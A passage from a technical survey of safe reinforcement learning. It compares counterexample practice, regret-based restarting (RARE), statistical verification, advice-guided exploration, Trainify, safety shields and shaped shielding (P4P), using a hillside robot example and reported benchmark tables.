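- HybridGrid: the layout is the same as in DiscreteGrid, but positions are continuous and the length of each move varies.
- MarsRover: a rover has to reach a target on a map of a Martian canyon without entering unsafe areas.

They compared it with standard Q-learning, or with deep Q-learning where the states were continuous. In the two environments with discrete states, they also compared it with logically constrained learning, which rewards the agent for satisfying a temporal-logic formula. The table shows the safety rates during training, averaged over ten runs.

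| Environment | Required safety rate (1 − λ) | Standard learning | Logically constrained learning | Counterexample practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 0.80 | 0.299 | 0.387 | 0.572 |
| FrozenLake8x8 | 0.65 | 0.339 | 0.401 | 0.443 |
| HybridGrid | 0.80 | 0.548 | – | 0.687 |
| MarsRover | 0.80 | 0.681 | – | 0.775 |

Counterexample practice had the highest safety rate in every environment. Ji and Filieri report average improvements of 40.3 per cent over standard learning and 29.1 per cent over logically constrained learning. Both figures are averages of relative increases, and DiscreteGrid raises the first considerably, with an increase of 91 per cent compared with 14 to 31 per cent in the other three environments.

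The 40.3 per cent is the increase in the safety rate, although the abstract describes it as a reduction in safety violations. If the violation rate is 1 minus the safety rate, violations fell by about 29 per cent on average compared with standard learning, and by about 19 per cent compared with logically constrained learning. That is a useful reduction, but the agent in DiscreteGrid had a violation rate of about 43 per cent over its training. Its safety rate later passed the required level, and it needed no more offline practice after the first 1,000 episodes.

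The extra safety reduced the reward only slightly, except in MarsRover, where the final reward was 0.86 compared with 0.947 for deep Q-learning. Ji and Filieri suggest that safer exploration may be slower to find the best policy. The boxes also can't match the outlines of the unsafe areas on Mars exactly. If a safe gap between two unsafe areas is narrower than the smallest permitted box, the map may keep labelling it unsafe, and offline practice will then discourage the agent from using it.

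On a laptop, the average solving time for the optimisation ranged from 0.08 seconds in DiscreteGrid to 3.87 seconds in MarsRover. Each offline phase used between 6 and 21 counterexamples on average.

The main limitation is that the agent has to visit unsafe states before the program can warn it about them. The robot on the hillside would fall several times before its first offline practice. It would also have to slide for real before the simulation could include a slide, because the simulation replays recorded steps. Ji and Filieri gave their agents no prior information, but they note that the program can start from an existing map or from recorded paths. A designer who has already analysed the hillside could therefore provide the counterexample before the first episode, along with a few example steps from a simulator.

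### Testing the policy during training

Gros and colleagues' method, RARE, needs a simulator that can start an episode from any state the agent has visited. Training alternates with evaluation stages, in which statistical model checking estimates how well the current policy does from many states, for example how often it reaches the goal. The next round of training concentrates on the states where the policy has the most room for improvement.

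Earlier versions of the method evaluated only the task's own starting states, so they depended on a large and varied set of these. RARE also keeps an archive of states that the agent has visited. It selects a state for the archive in one of two ways:

- The agent's estimate for the state disagrees with the reward and the estimate one step later, which suggests that it has not learned the state's value properly.
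- The state is unfamiliar. To measure this, one neural network learns to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. Its predictions are poor for states that it has rarely seen.

The program then reduces the archive to a fixed size, such as 151 states on the Maze map of Racetrack, the driving test. In the experiments, an evaluation stage every 10,000 episodes had to estimate each state's probability of reaching the goal to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. A standard statistical bound requires 738 simulated runs per state, or about 111,000 for the whole archive, whereas the training itself lasted only 100,000 episodes. More efficient statistics need fewer runs, but the method suits tasks where simulation takes little compute.

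One variant starts more training episodes in the selected states. The other chooses restart states without regard to the evaluation, but when the network learns from stored experience, it more often replays episodes that began in the selected states. Both still give weight to the task's original starting states so that the agent doesn't forget how to begin the task.

### Why the worst state is not always the best place to practise

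An agent gains nothing from practising in a state where every policy fails. RARE therefore ranks states by regret, the difference between the best achievable result and the current one. The figures below are for a robot on the hillside that currently always takes the short path.

| State | Best probability of reaching G | Current probability | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| s1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
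| s2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot does worst at c, but it can only improve at s0.

RARE estimates the best achievable result as the best one recorded so far in nearby states. If there is no record, the estimate is a perfect result, which makes the agent practise there at least once. This estimate can be misleading. If the robot has taken the short path at every evaluation so far, the best recorded result at s0 is 0.8, and the estimated regret is 0. A model checker would give the correct best achievable result, which is 1, so formal analysis of a model could improve this part of the method.

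Gros and colleagues tested the effect of regret on a Racetrack map with a narrow passage where even a good driver often fails. Go-Explore, an existing method that restarts in the states the agent has visited least often, found no solution for that area. A version of RARE that used only poor results to choose where to practise solved it, but kept practising there after further improvement was impossible. With regret, the agent practised there less, achieved a higher average return and was more likely to reach the goal.

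On a different map, deep Q-learning reached the goal with a probability of 0.50, Go-Explore with 0.65 and RARE with 0.74. In the main comparison on three maps, RARE did about as well as the other methods on the easiest map and better on the other two. In a grid with a door and moving obstacles, deep Q-learning never found the goal, but Go-Explore did, and RARE outperformed Go-Explore. These averages exclude agents that never reached the goal, so they do not show how often training failed completely.

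Restarting has a different effect from practising inside a counterexample. If RARE starts the robot at s0, the robot still slips with probability 0.2, so it learns the odds accurately and, with the original reward, still learns to take the short path.

### More accidents in the simulator

Restarting in risky states can increase the number of accidents during training. Gros and colleagues accept this and call their approach "risk-confronting exploration". The extra accidents are harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable on real equipment. Real equipment also can't be reset instantly to the moment before a crash, so outside a simulator the method needs a second policy that can drive the agent to a chosen state.

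In the bachelor's thesis *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*, Scherer (2025) extended RARE to simulated robots with continuous movement. In one task, a robot had to drive fast around a circle while staying between the walls. In the other, it had to reach one target after another among obstacles. A crash ended the episode. Scherer added RARE to two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, and expected more crashes during training.

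This happened clearly with PPO in the circle task when each crash also brought a penalty. The agents with RARE crashed more often for both types of robot and at both difficulty levels with walls. But without the penalty, they sometimes crashed less often than agents with PPO alone. Scherer suggests that the agents may quickly learn to handle the critical states and then avoid crashes later.

The results for the finished policies were also mixed. With the car-like robot at medium difficulty, RARE reduced the standard deviation of PPO's survival probability across five runs from 0.22 to 0.06, but also slightly lowered the average. With the simpler robot at the highest difficulty, SAC without RARE survived almost every episode, while both variants of RARE had considerably lower survival rates.

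A survival rate can be misleading by itself, as one result in the target task shows. With rewards only at the targets, PPO alone survived 85 per cent of episodes and PPO with RARE only 36 per cent. However, reaching one target earned 5, and the average reward was 1.30 without RARE and 5.58 with it. Scherer concludes that the agent without RARE probably survived by doing very little. Each method had only one training run in the target task, so the comparison is weak evidence about either algorithm.

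Scherer also identifies a problem with the archive, which grouped states by the robot's position. In the target task, the obstacles moved between episodes, so the same position could be safe in one episode and dangerous in another. If the archive merges these states, the robot can end up practising in the wrong situation.

### Extending the region where the policy is safe

Statistical model checking can also be used to start training with easy situations and add harder ones as the agent passes its tests. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) begin with a small region of starting states calculated from a simplified linear model of the robot. They train a policy on a set of scenarios from this region, each with a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, then test it on new scenarios. If the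 policy fails in one, they add that scenario to the training set and resume training. Once it passes, they enlarge the region.

The policy passes if it has no failures in enough random tests to support a statistical guarantee. The guarantee applies to scenarios drawn at random from the region and to a limited number of steps.

The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified ones for a cart-pole and 224.04 times as large for a quadrotor. These figures compare volumes, so the same widening in each direction produces a larger ratio when there are more state variables. A cart-pole usually has four variables and a quadrotor twelve, so if the regions grew evenly, both figures correspond to about 57 per cent more room in each direction. The guarantees also differ, since a mathematical certificate covers every state in its region as long as the modelling assumptions hold,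 whereas the statistical one allows a small probability of failure.

Curcio and colleagues also tested the policies on a physical cart-pole and quadrotor. The final policies worked better than those from the first stage, which suggests that the size of the tested region can help engineers decide whether a policy is ready for use.

Late in training, an agent may have too few accidents to learn much from, even though a verifier can still find failures. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) describes a system that starts with reward shaping and adds generated counterexamples to the agent's stored experience when accidents become this rare. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) applies the idea to a trained policy, using a loop that finds counterexamples, adjusts the policy to remove them and searches again. If a verifier does the searching and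 the loop ends, the policy is safe, but the loop is not guaranteed to end.

### Advice about what to explore next

Temporal logic can also guide exploration without changing the reward. *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues) modifies R-MAX, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment. R-MAX treats every action it has not yet learned about as if it brings the highest possible reward, so in practice the agent heads for the nearest unknown action, tries it and adds the result to its model.

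Their version ranks the unknown actions by a piece of advice, such as "get the key, then go to the door, and always avoid nails". A program translates the advice into automata, which track how much of it the agent has followed. For each unknown action, the agent estimates how many steps it would need after taking that action to make progress, such as reaching the key. It prefers the action with the lowest estimate, unless it expects that action to violate the advice. If it expects every unknown action to violate it, the agent tries one anyway.

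The agent needs some background knowledge to make these estimates. In the tests, this was just the distance to an object along the grid, ignoring walls. If the key is three cells to the right, the agent estimates that the key will be two steps away after it moves right, even if a wall blocks the route.

The most informative test used ten random maps, each with four rooms of 25 × 25 cells. Nails, holes and walls each had a one-in-nine chance of appearing in any cell. Stepping on nails lost the agent 10 points, while falling into a hole lost it 1,000 and ended the episode. Without advice, the agent never reached the final door in 50,000 training steps. Advice to collect keys and open doors was not enough, because the agent always fell into a hole first. Advice to avoid nails and holes gave better results, and combining both kinds of advice gave the best.

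Advice can also slow learning. In a single large room with one key and one door, agents that received advice about the key quickly found a good policy but took longer than ordinary R-MAX to find the best one. They headed for the key and neglected unknown cells nearby.

As with potential-based shaping, bad advice can't prevent the agent from eventually learning the best policy, or a nearly optimal one if actions have random outcomes. This is because the agent eventually explores every action it can reach. For the same reason, safety advice only postpones dangerous actions. On the hillside, the agent might explore the long path first, but given enough time it would also try "short" and learn about the slope by falling.

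### Dividing the states where the policy fails

A neural network can choose different actions in states that are almost identical, which makes its policy hard to verify. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by training the network on boxes of states. The network receives only the lower and upper limits of the box that contains the current state, so it chooses the same action everywhere in the box. The method requires an exact model of how each action changes the state, and it covers only systems without random outcomes.

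After a round of training, a program calculates which boxes the system can reach from each box. In one test, a car has to climb a hill. Suppose its position is between 0 and 0.2 and its velocity is between 0 and 0.02. After one step its position can be anywhere from 0 to 0.22, so the program adds a transition to every box that overlaps the possible positions and velocities. A model checker then tests the requirements, such as "the car always reaches the hilltop eventually".

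If a requirement fails, the program splits the boxes where it fails, but only along the variables that the requirement mentions. For the hilltop requirement, it would split the positions into 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2 but would not split the velocities. It then trains the network again, and the network can now choose a different action in each half. The program repeats this until the policy meets all the requirements.

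Some of the failures are false alarms, because the calculated ranges can include states that the system never reaches. A requirement may then fail on the map but hold in reality. Jin and colleagues don't check for false alarms before splitting the box. The extra splits add rounds of training but make the map more accurate.

The tests covered six control tasks and 16 combinations of network and requirement. All 16 passed verification. When the networks were trained conventionally, a different tool, Verisig 2.0, verified only 8. The difference is partly due to the tools, because Verisig could not handle the type of requirement in six of the eight unverified cases and gave no clear answer in the other two. Simulation found violations in three of those eight unverified cases. The two kinds of training earned similar rewards.

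Trainify offers a stronger guarantee for the finished policy than restarting or counterexample practice, because the model checker covers every starting state in the map. But smaller boxes only let the network make finer distinctions; they don't change the reward. If the highest-reward policy violates a requirement, as on the hillside, further splitting gives the agent no reason to choose a safer one, and the cycle might never end.

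## Fourth view: block dangerous actions during learning

Advice, penalties and extra practice all change what the agent prefers, but they leave every action open to it, so the robot on the hillside can still choose "short" on its first attempt. The fourth view is that the designer should take this choice away. Before training, an analyst uses the model to compute a shield that blocks every action that could lead to danger. If the model is right, the robot never falls, even in its first episode.

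The other methods can't guarantee this because they work through the agent's estimates, which start out wrong. A shield works equally well whether or not the agent has learned anything.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) surveyed methods that guarantee safety during both training and use. They classified all 47 papers they found by how the method changes the agent's actions. The guarantee always depends on a model that covers everything relevant to safety.

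### From a winning region to a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the earliest shield constructions for reinforcement learning. The construction needs an automaton for the safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment. The model needs no probabilities and can leave out anything that does not affect safety.

A program combines the two into a game between the agent and the environment, which the agent wins if it never violates the requirement. The program computes the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can win whatever the environment does. The shield then allows an action only if every possible next state is in that region. At s0, it allows "long" and blocks "short".

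In one example, an agent controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The agent tries to save energy and has to learn how energy use depends on the water level.

The resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the agent could close the valve again, and none might flow out. The program derived this limit, which is not in the requirement, from the flow rates and the three-second rule, using a game with 602 states.

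Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct and interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation, whatever the agent does next.

The proof of correctness covers only environments that behave as the model describes. In the game, the agent wins if the environment does anything the model rules out. If this happens in the real environment, the shield therefore stops restricting the agent altogether.

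### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of safe actions, a technique known as action masking. A deep Q-learning agent then explores only the listed actions and maximizes only over them in its updates. If the shield acts after, it checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

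Masking leaves the final choice to the agent, but the shield has to identify all the safe actions at every step, and the learning algorithm has to accept that list. With replacement, the shield only has to check the action the agent chose and, if it is unsafe, supply a safe one. Replacement also works with an already trained policy that wasn't designed for use with a shield.

The alternative can be a random safe action or a fixed one, such as braking. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank several actions so that the shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one. When actions are numbers, such as steering angles, the shield can instead choose the safe action closest to the agent's choice. Krasowski and colleagues call this action projection. It changes the agent's behaviour as little as possible at each step but makes the agent explore the edge of the safe range much more than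 the interior.

They compared the three approaches using five learning algorithms on two control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor. All three approaches kept the agent safe. Replacement gave the best average performance, although it is comparatively simple to build.

### What the learner records after a replacement

Suppose the robot chooses "short" and the shield executes "long" instead. The robot then has to update its estimates from a result that its chosen action didn't produce. Krasowski and colleagues describe four ways to handle this. The table shows each one for a robot that has learned the long path is worth 0.64 but still has its starting estimate of 0 for "short".

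| What the robot records | Value at which "short" settles |
|---|---|
| "short", with the result of "long" | 0.64 |
| "short", with the result of "long" and a penalty of 1 | −0.36 |
| "long", with its own result | 0 |
| "long" with its own result, and "short" with the penalty | −0.36 |

In the first row, the robot learns that both actions are equally good. This is true while the shield replaces every "short" with "long", but believing it would be dangerous without the shield. With a penalty, the robot learns to avoid "short" without ever falling. Even then, Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may contain unsafe actions, so they keep the shield active after training.

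The evidence on such penalties is mixed. They improved training in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues. But when Alshiekh and colleagues trained a robot to visit two regions of a 15 × 9 grid without hitting a moving opponent, the only version that found the best path ranked three actions and received no penalty for the ones the shield rejected.

In a 9 × 9 grid, an agent with no shield and a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward, whereas a shielded agent did. The shield took two seconds to compute. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, a shield prevented violations but did not change how well the agent learned.

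A shield does not prevent a learning algorithm from converging. As long as the shield always follows the same rule for replacing actions, the environment and the shield together form another MDP, so Q-learning can find the best policy among those the shield permits. The agent may also need to observe the shield's state. In the water tank, for example, its observations must include the time since the valve last switched.

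### Shields that allow some risk

Sometimes every action carries some risk, and a shield that insists on certainty would block them all. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore compares the risks of the available actions. Here risk(s, a) is the least risk of action a in state s, as in the analysis of the hillside. With a parameter δ between 0 and 1, the shield permits action a in state s if

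δ × risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s

The shield permits only the safest actions when δ is 1 and blocks nothing when δ is 0. When δ is 0.25, it permits actions up to four times as risky as the safest one. It always permits the safest action, so the agent always has an action available.

On the hillside, the lowest risk at s0 is 0, so this rule permits "short" only if δ × 0.2 is at most 0. Any δ above 0 therefore blocks it, just as an absolute shield would. If loose rocks gave the long path a risk of 0.05, the shield would permit "short" for any δ up to 0.25.

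*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed limit ε instead. The shield allows an action if its risk within the next h steps is at most ε. If h is at least 2, a limit of 0.1 blocks "short", whose risk is 0.2, but a limit of 0.25 allows it. With the limit of 0.25, the agent learns to take the short path and falls one time in five.

A fixed risk limit may leave the robot with no permitted action. At c, every action has a risk of 1, so the shield needs a fallback, such as braking or taking the safest action available, though neither would prevent the fall here. If the shield allows "short", the robot will sometimes fall.

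Jansen and colleagues tested their rule on Pac-Man. The agent earned 10 points for each dot and 500 for collecting them all. It lost 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost caught it. The shield looked ten steps ahead and became less strict when the agent stopped making progress. The results below cover 300 training episodes.

| Map and number of ghosts | Average score without shield | Average score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
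|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

The shield improved the score on every map, but on the largest one the agent still never won. According to Jansen and colleagues, looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man.

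They also trained a forklift to collect packages in a warehouse with other forklifts. Shielding only the two crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful episodes from 16 to 31 per cent, and shielding eight raised it to 71 per cent. A shield can therefore be useful even if it covers only the most dangerous places.

Könighofer and colleagues tested limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 on a simulated delivery drone that wind could push into buildings. Lower limits led to fewer crashes. The drone with a limit of 0 took a long detour around the buildings. The drones with the two higher limits flew between them, slightly farther from the walls. These drones learned faster and earned more reward than the drone with a limit of 0 and the drone without a shield.

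### How small risks add up

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole episode. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a chain of four steps. At each step, action A is safe and action B causes an accident with probability 0.1. The designer wants the total risk over the four steps to be at most 0.1.

At the first step, the shield permits B, because an agent that takes B once and A from then on has a total risk of 0.1. If the agent survives, the same calculation gives 0.1 at the second step, so the shield permits B again. An agent that takes B at every step has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, although the shield approved every action.

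The calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but nothing makes it do so. If B brings more reward, the agent will learn to take B every time.

A shield could track the risks the agent has already taken and permit B only once. Könighofer and colleagues prefer not to do this, because such a shield is hard to compute and restricts the agent because of risks it has already survived. They accept that total risk may exceed the limit under their own rule.

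### Limiting the total risk

Ideally, a shield would keep the total risk within the limit for every agent and never interfere with an agent that would have stayed within the limit anyway. An absolute shield does both when the limit is 0. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can do both, whatever rule it uses.

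The proof uses a five-state MDP that could describe a drone that the wind carries to a northern or southern landing site with equal probability. At either site, a slow landing is safe and a fast landing always ends in a crash. The limit on total risk is 0.5.

A drone that lands fast at only one site, north or south, crashes in half of its flights, which is within the limit. A drone that lands fast at both sites always crashes. But the shield observes the drone at only one site per flight. If it permits fast landings at both sites, the drone that always crashes exceeds the limit. If it blocks them at either site, it interferes with a drone that was within the limit.

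The shield therefore has to assume something about what the agent would have done elsewhere. An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken so far, weighted by the probability of reaching each point, and blocks any action that would push the total over the limit. In the four-step chain, this permits B once and keeps the total risk at 0.1. With the two landing sites, it permits fast landings at both, so it does not guarantee safety.

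A pessimistic shield assumes the worst behaviour elsewhere. It guarantees the limit but blocks fast landings at both sites. In the experiments, it permitted about as little as an absolute shield.

Heck and colleagues look for shields between these extremes. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and add riskier choices one at a time in the order they appear in a log of the agent's behaviour, so the final shield depends on that order. After each addition, a program computes the highest total risk of any permitted policy and keeps the addition only if that risk is within the limit. If a fast landing in the north comes first in the log, the program accepts it because the highest total risk is 0.5. It then rejects a fast landing in the south, which would raise the highest total risk to 1.

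The program can also build the shield during training. The shield then blocks a risky choice the first time the agent makes it and may permit it from the next episode on. Updating the shield during an episode would be unsafe. Whichever site the drone reached, the shield would not yet have permitted any fast landings, so it would permit one there, and a drone that always landed fast would crash on every flight.

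These shields check the agent's probability of choosing each action, as well as the action it picks. On the hillside, they can therefore enforce a 5 per cent limit on falls, which no fixed penalty could express, by capping the robot's probability of choosing "short" at 0.25.

In one test, a delivery drone trained only for reward had a 24 per cent risk of crashing without a shield, above the limit of 20 per cent.

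| Shield | Total risk | Share of the agent's choices permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0% | 21% |
| Limit on the added risk of each step | 24% | 100% |
| Built during training | 16% | 54% |
| Built from a log | 20% | 66% |
| Built from a log, ignoring history | 5% | 24% |

The limit on each step had no effect in this test, while the history-based shields stayed within the limit and permitted far more than the absolute shield. The original δ rule permitted no risky actions in any of the four environments because each had a zero-risk policy, as the hillside does.

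The new shields also adapt slowly because they depend on history. When the same drone chose actions at random, the shield built from a log permitted no more than the absolute one, probably because random behaviour rarely produces the same history twice. A shield that ignored history permitted more in that case.

The limit applies to each episode separately, so a total risk of 5 per cent could still mean 50 falls in 1,000 training episodes. Heck and colleagues also assume that the designer knows every transition probability, which an absolute shield does not require.

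### Safe but never arriving

A shield uses only the information about danger from the formal analysis, not the information about the goal. If the robot could also wait at s0, the shield would let it wait forever, and a robot that had never reached G would have no incentive to leave.

Whether a shield speeds up learning depends on what the wrong actions do. In the ten-step chain from the first section, an agent that acted at random reached the reward about once in 1,024 episodes. If every wrong action causes a crash, the shield blocks them all and the agent succeeds in its first episode. But the shield blocks nothing if every wrong action ends the episode harmlessly, so the agent still needs about 1,024 episodes.

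A shield can also make the goal harder to find by closing the quickest route, as it does on the hillside.

Könighofer and colleagues discuss a partial remedy. The shield can keep the agent out of dead ends, for example by preventing a drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination. The agent can then always reach its goal, and eventually will if it keeps exploring at random. But the shield doesn't guide the agent toward the goal, so in a long task, reaching it may take far longer than training lasts.

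### Planning for Potential

The missing knowledge of the goal can come from the first view. *Planning for potential* (Den Hengst, François-Lavet and colleagues, 2022) uses a shield to keep the agent away from danger and potential-based shaping to lead it towards the goal.

Den Hengst and colleagues begin by noting that the best safe policy can never achieve a higher return than the best policy overall, because safe policies are a subset of all policies. On the hillside, the best safe return is 0.64 and the best overall return is 0.8. Much earlier work on shields used tasks in which unsafe behaviour also lowered the reward, which they point out is a special case. In healthcare and finance, rules often exist because breaking them would increase the reward.

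According to their analysis, safety costs nothing if the shortest safe route to the goal is as short as the shortest route overall. Otherwise, unsafe policies can be expected to do better, and every step that the rules add is one more step the agent has to learn. Their method, abbreviated P4P, is meant to offset this extra difficulty:

1. A program combines the safety rules with a simplified model of the environment and computes the winning region and the shield, as Alshiekh and colleagues do.
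2. For each state p in the winning region, it computes Δ(p), the smallest number of steps in which the agent could reach the goal using only permitted actions.
3. It gives each state the potential Φ(p) = c × (Δ(p₀) − Δ(p)), where p₀ is the starting state and c is a positive number. The potential therefore measures progress since the start.
4. During training, the agent chooses only permitted actions, and each step brings the ordinary reward plus γΦ(p′) − Φ(p).

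The designer can set c to the highest reward divided by the starting distance, which gives 1/3 on the hillside. The potentials of s0, s1 and s2 are then 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and G has potential 0 because the episode ends there. Along the long path, the robot receives about 0.27, 0.2 and 0.33 instead of 0, 0 and 1. The return is still 0.64, but the robot now receives a reward on its first step. If it could wait at s1, it would lose about 0.07 per step.

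Shaping alone would leave the robot on the short path. The shield removes that path, and shaping then does not change which safe policy is best, even if the goal or the distances are wrong.

The distance also rewards steps that matter only because of the rules. In one example, a car has to leave a car park but may not drive until the gate is open. Pressing the gate button earns nothing in the original task, but P4P adds a reward of γc because pressing it reduces the distance to the exit from three steps to two.

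### Tests on a grid and a bank's chatbot

The first test used a grid in which the agent had to visit four areas in order without entering certain cells. It received a reward of 1 at the end and 0 otherwise, and entering a forbidden cell did not reduce its reward. Den Hengst and colleagues trained Q-learning agents for 10,000 episodes and repeated each experiment ten times. A shielded agent and an unrestricted agent both eventually found their best routes, but P4P needed significantly fewer episodes than either.

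The choice of c hardly mattered. The average cost of a step was about 0.008, and P4P worked well with c set to 0.00001 and to 2. A version that estimated c during training was slightly slower, because it first had to collect data.

In the second, much harder test, a chatbot had to recommend a bank product to a simulated customer. The chatbot lost 1 point for each turn of the conversation and earned 20 points at the end if it had provided the information the customer needed. It had 38 possible actions, and 136 yes-or-no variables described the conversation so far.

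Den Hengst and colleagues worked with two experts to turn a real regulatory document into six temporal-logic rules. For example, the chatbot could not recommend anything until it knew the customer's objective, and it had to explain a product's expected result and check that the customer understood. The goal for the distance calculation was to make a recommendation. The researchers trained five deep Q-learning agents per method on 30,000 conversations each.

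| Method | Conversations that broke the rules | Average number of turns | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no shaping | 80% | 7.7 | 66% |
| Shaping only | 74% | 9.5 | At least as good as without shaping |
| Shield only | 0% | 11.9 | 0% |
| Shield and shaping (P4P) | 0% | 10.0 | Comparable to no shield |

The agent with only a shield broke no rules, but it never helped a customer. Its average reward was −11.93, exactly the penalty for the turns it took. The rules require several steps in the right order before a recommendation, and the agent apparently never found a sequence that worked. An agent that also had shaping received a reward for each of these steps and learned the task.

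With shaping alone, the chatbot still broke the rules in about three out of four conversations, even though the distances took the rules into account.

P4P's success rate is consistent with the bound on safe policies. The bound compares the best possible policies, and the unrestricted agent, which failed in a third of its conversations, may not have found the best one. Den Hengst and colleagues found that P4P's advantage over the shield alone grew as they added rules.

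If the shortest safe route depends on a customer giving an unusual answer, the potential will direct the agent towards a route that rarely works. The agent can learn to ignore this guidance, but only by trial and error. P4P also needs someone to describe the goal in the same terms as the rules. Describing the goal was easy for a recommendation but may be harder when the reward depends on something the model leaves out.

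## Whether guidance prevents accidents, and whether its effect lasts

A shield can prevent every fall during training, but it protects the robot only while the shield is active. Advice, penalties and extra practice can't rule out falls, but they change how the robot learns to act, so their effect lasts after training.

Can rewards alone keep accidents low while the agent is still learning? And does an agent that a shield has kept away from danger learn to avoid it?

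### How far rewards can lower the accident rate

Under ε-greedy exploration with ε at 0.1, a robot that already prefers the long path still falls in 1 per cent of episodes. No reward can lower this rate, because the random moves don't depend on the robot's estimates. Reducing ε to 0.01 lowers the rate to 0.1 per cent, but the robot then explores only a tenth as often.

The robot falls more often before it prefers the long path, and advice can shorten this period more than a penalty can. With a potential of 1 for "long" and 0 for "short", in the style of Jiang and colleagues, the robot prefers the long path in its first episode. But the effect of advice fades, so a designer who wants few falls both early and late also needs a penalty.

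More training doesn't remove the problem either. In all four of Ji and Filieri's environments, the safety rate during training stayed below the required level.

### Shaping against an opponent that learns

*On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) tested shaping against a moving opponent. The agent had to cross a 6 × 6 grid from one corner to the opposite corner. It received a reward of 100 at the goal, −100 for a collision and −1 for any other step. An episode also ended after 100 steps.

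Some opponents patrolled a fixed set of cells near the goal. If the agent could see its neighbouring cells, ordinary Q-learning brought collisions with these down to 7 per cent or less. Another opponent was itself a Q-learning agent, which earned 100 for every collision it caused. Against this one, the collision rate was still 41 per cent after 2,000 episodes, so the researchers tried three defences:

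- A potential based on the distance to the goal.
- A potential based on how often the agent had avoided a collision in each cell.
- A rule that if the agent's preferred action leads into the opponent's cell, it takes its second choice instead. This works like a one-step shield, except that it doesn't apply to random exploratory moves.

| Defence | Collision rate at the end | Total reward over 2,000 episodes | Calculated chance of reaching the goal in 100 steps |
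|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | −208,903 | 0 |
| Distance potential | 5% | 45,240 | 0.1 |
| Collision potential | 30% | −126,488 | 0 |
| Second-choice rule | 0% | −200,477 | 0 |

The distance potential contained no information about the opponent. It may have reduced collisions simply because an agent that heads for the goal spends less time within the opponent's reach. The collision potential contained information about danger, but Nouwou Mindom and colleagues explain that this information soon went out of date because the opponent moved at every step. The second-choice rule prevented collisions, but the agent kept moving out of the way and didn't reach the goal.

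They then built a Markov chain from each trained policy and analysed it with the model checker PRISM. They concluded that none of the four policies was safe, but all three properties they checked were about reaching the goal, not about collisions. The second-choice rule failed because the agent never reached the goal. The policy with the distance potential met the requirement to reach the goal with probability 1, although it collided with the opponent in one episode out of 20. This may be because the chain's states were the agent's 36 positions, with no separate state for a collision.

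The calculated 0.1 is also hard to reconcile with the rewards. The best possible return was 91, and an episode that ran out of time returned −100. If the total counts only the ordinary reward, the agent must have reached the goal in more than half of its episodes to average about 23 per episode. The study is therefore good evidence that shaping can reduce collisions, but its model checking provides little evidence about whether the resulting policies were safe.

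### A shield with a way back

*RECREG* trains two policies at once. The task policy learns to earn reward, and the backup policy learns only to avoid violations. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. The program estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and the backup policy controls every later step. If this risk is below a limit, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action instead.

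Suppose the robot can brake or steer at c. Braking always ends in a fall, but steering fails only one time in 100. The risk of "short" is then 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, so a limit of 0.01 allows it, while an absolute shield would block it. If the robot slips and proposes to brake, the backup policy steers instead.

The limits for the individual steps must add up to no more than the total risk the designer accepts. Dividing the total equally is very cautious. For example, a total of 0.05 over 400 steps allows only 0.000125 per step. *RECREG* therefore suggests keeping a running budget and subtracting only the immediate risk of each step, because also subtracting the later risk would count it twice.

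According to its main safety theorem, the total risk stays within the designer's limit whatever the task policy proposes. The proof does not account for any risk that even the backup policy can't avoid from the start, and this risk adds to the risks of the approved actions. The guarantee holds as stated when the backup policy can start with no risk, as on the hillside.

The program can calculate the risks from a known model, learn a model from experience, or learn the risks directly. Only the first protects the agent during the first episode. With the other two, the agent has to experience violations before the program can estimate how likely they are.

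### What a known model adds

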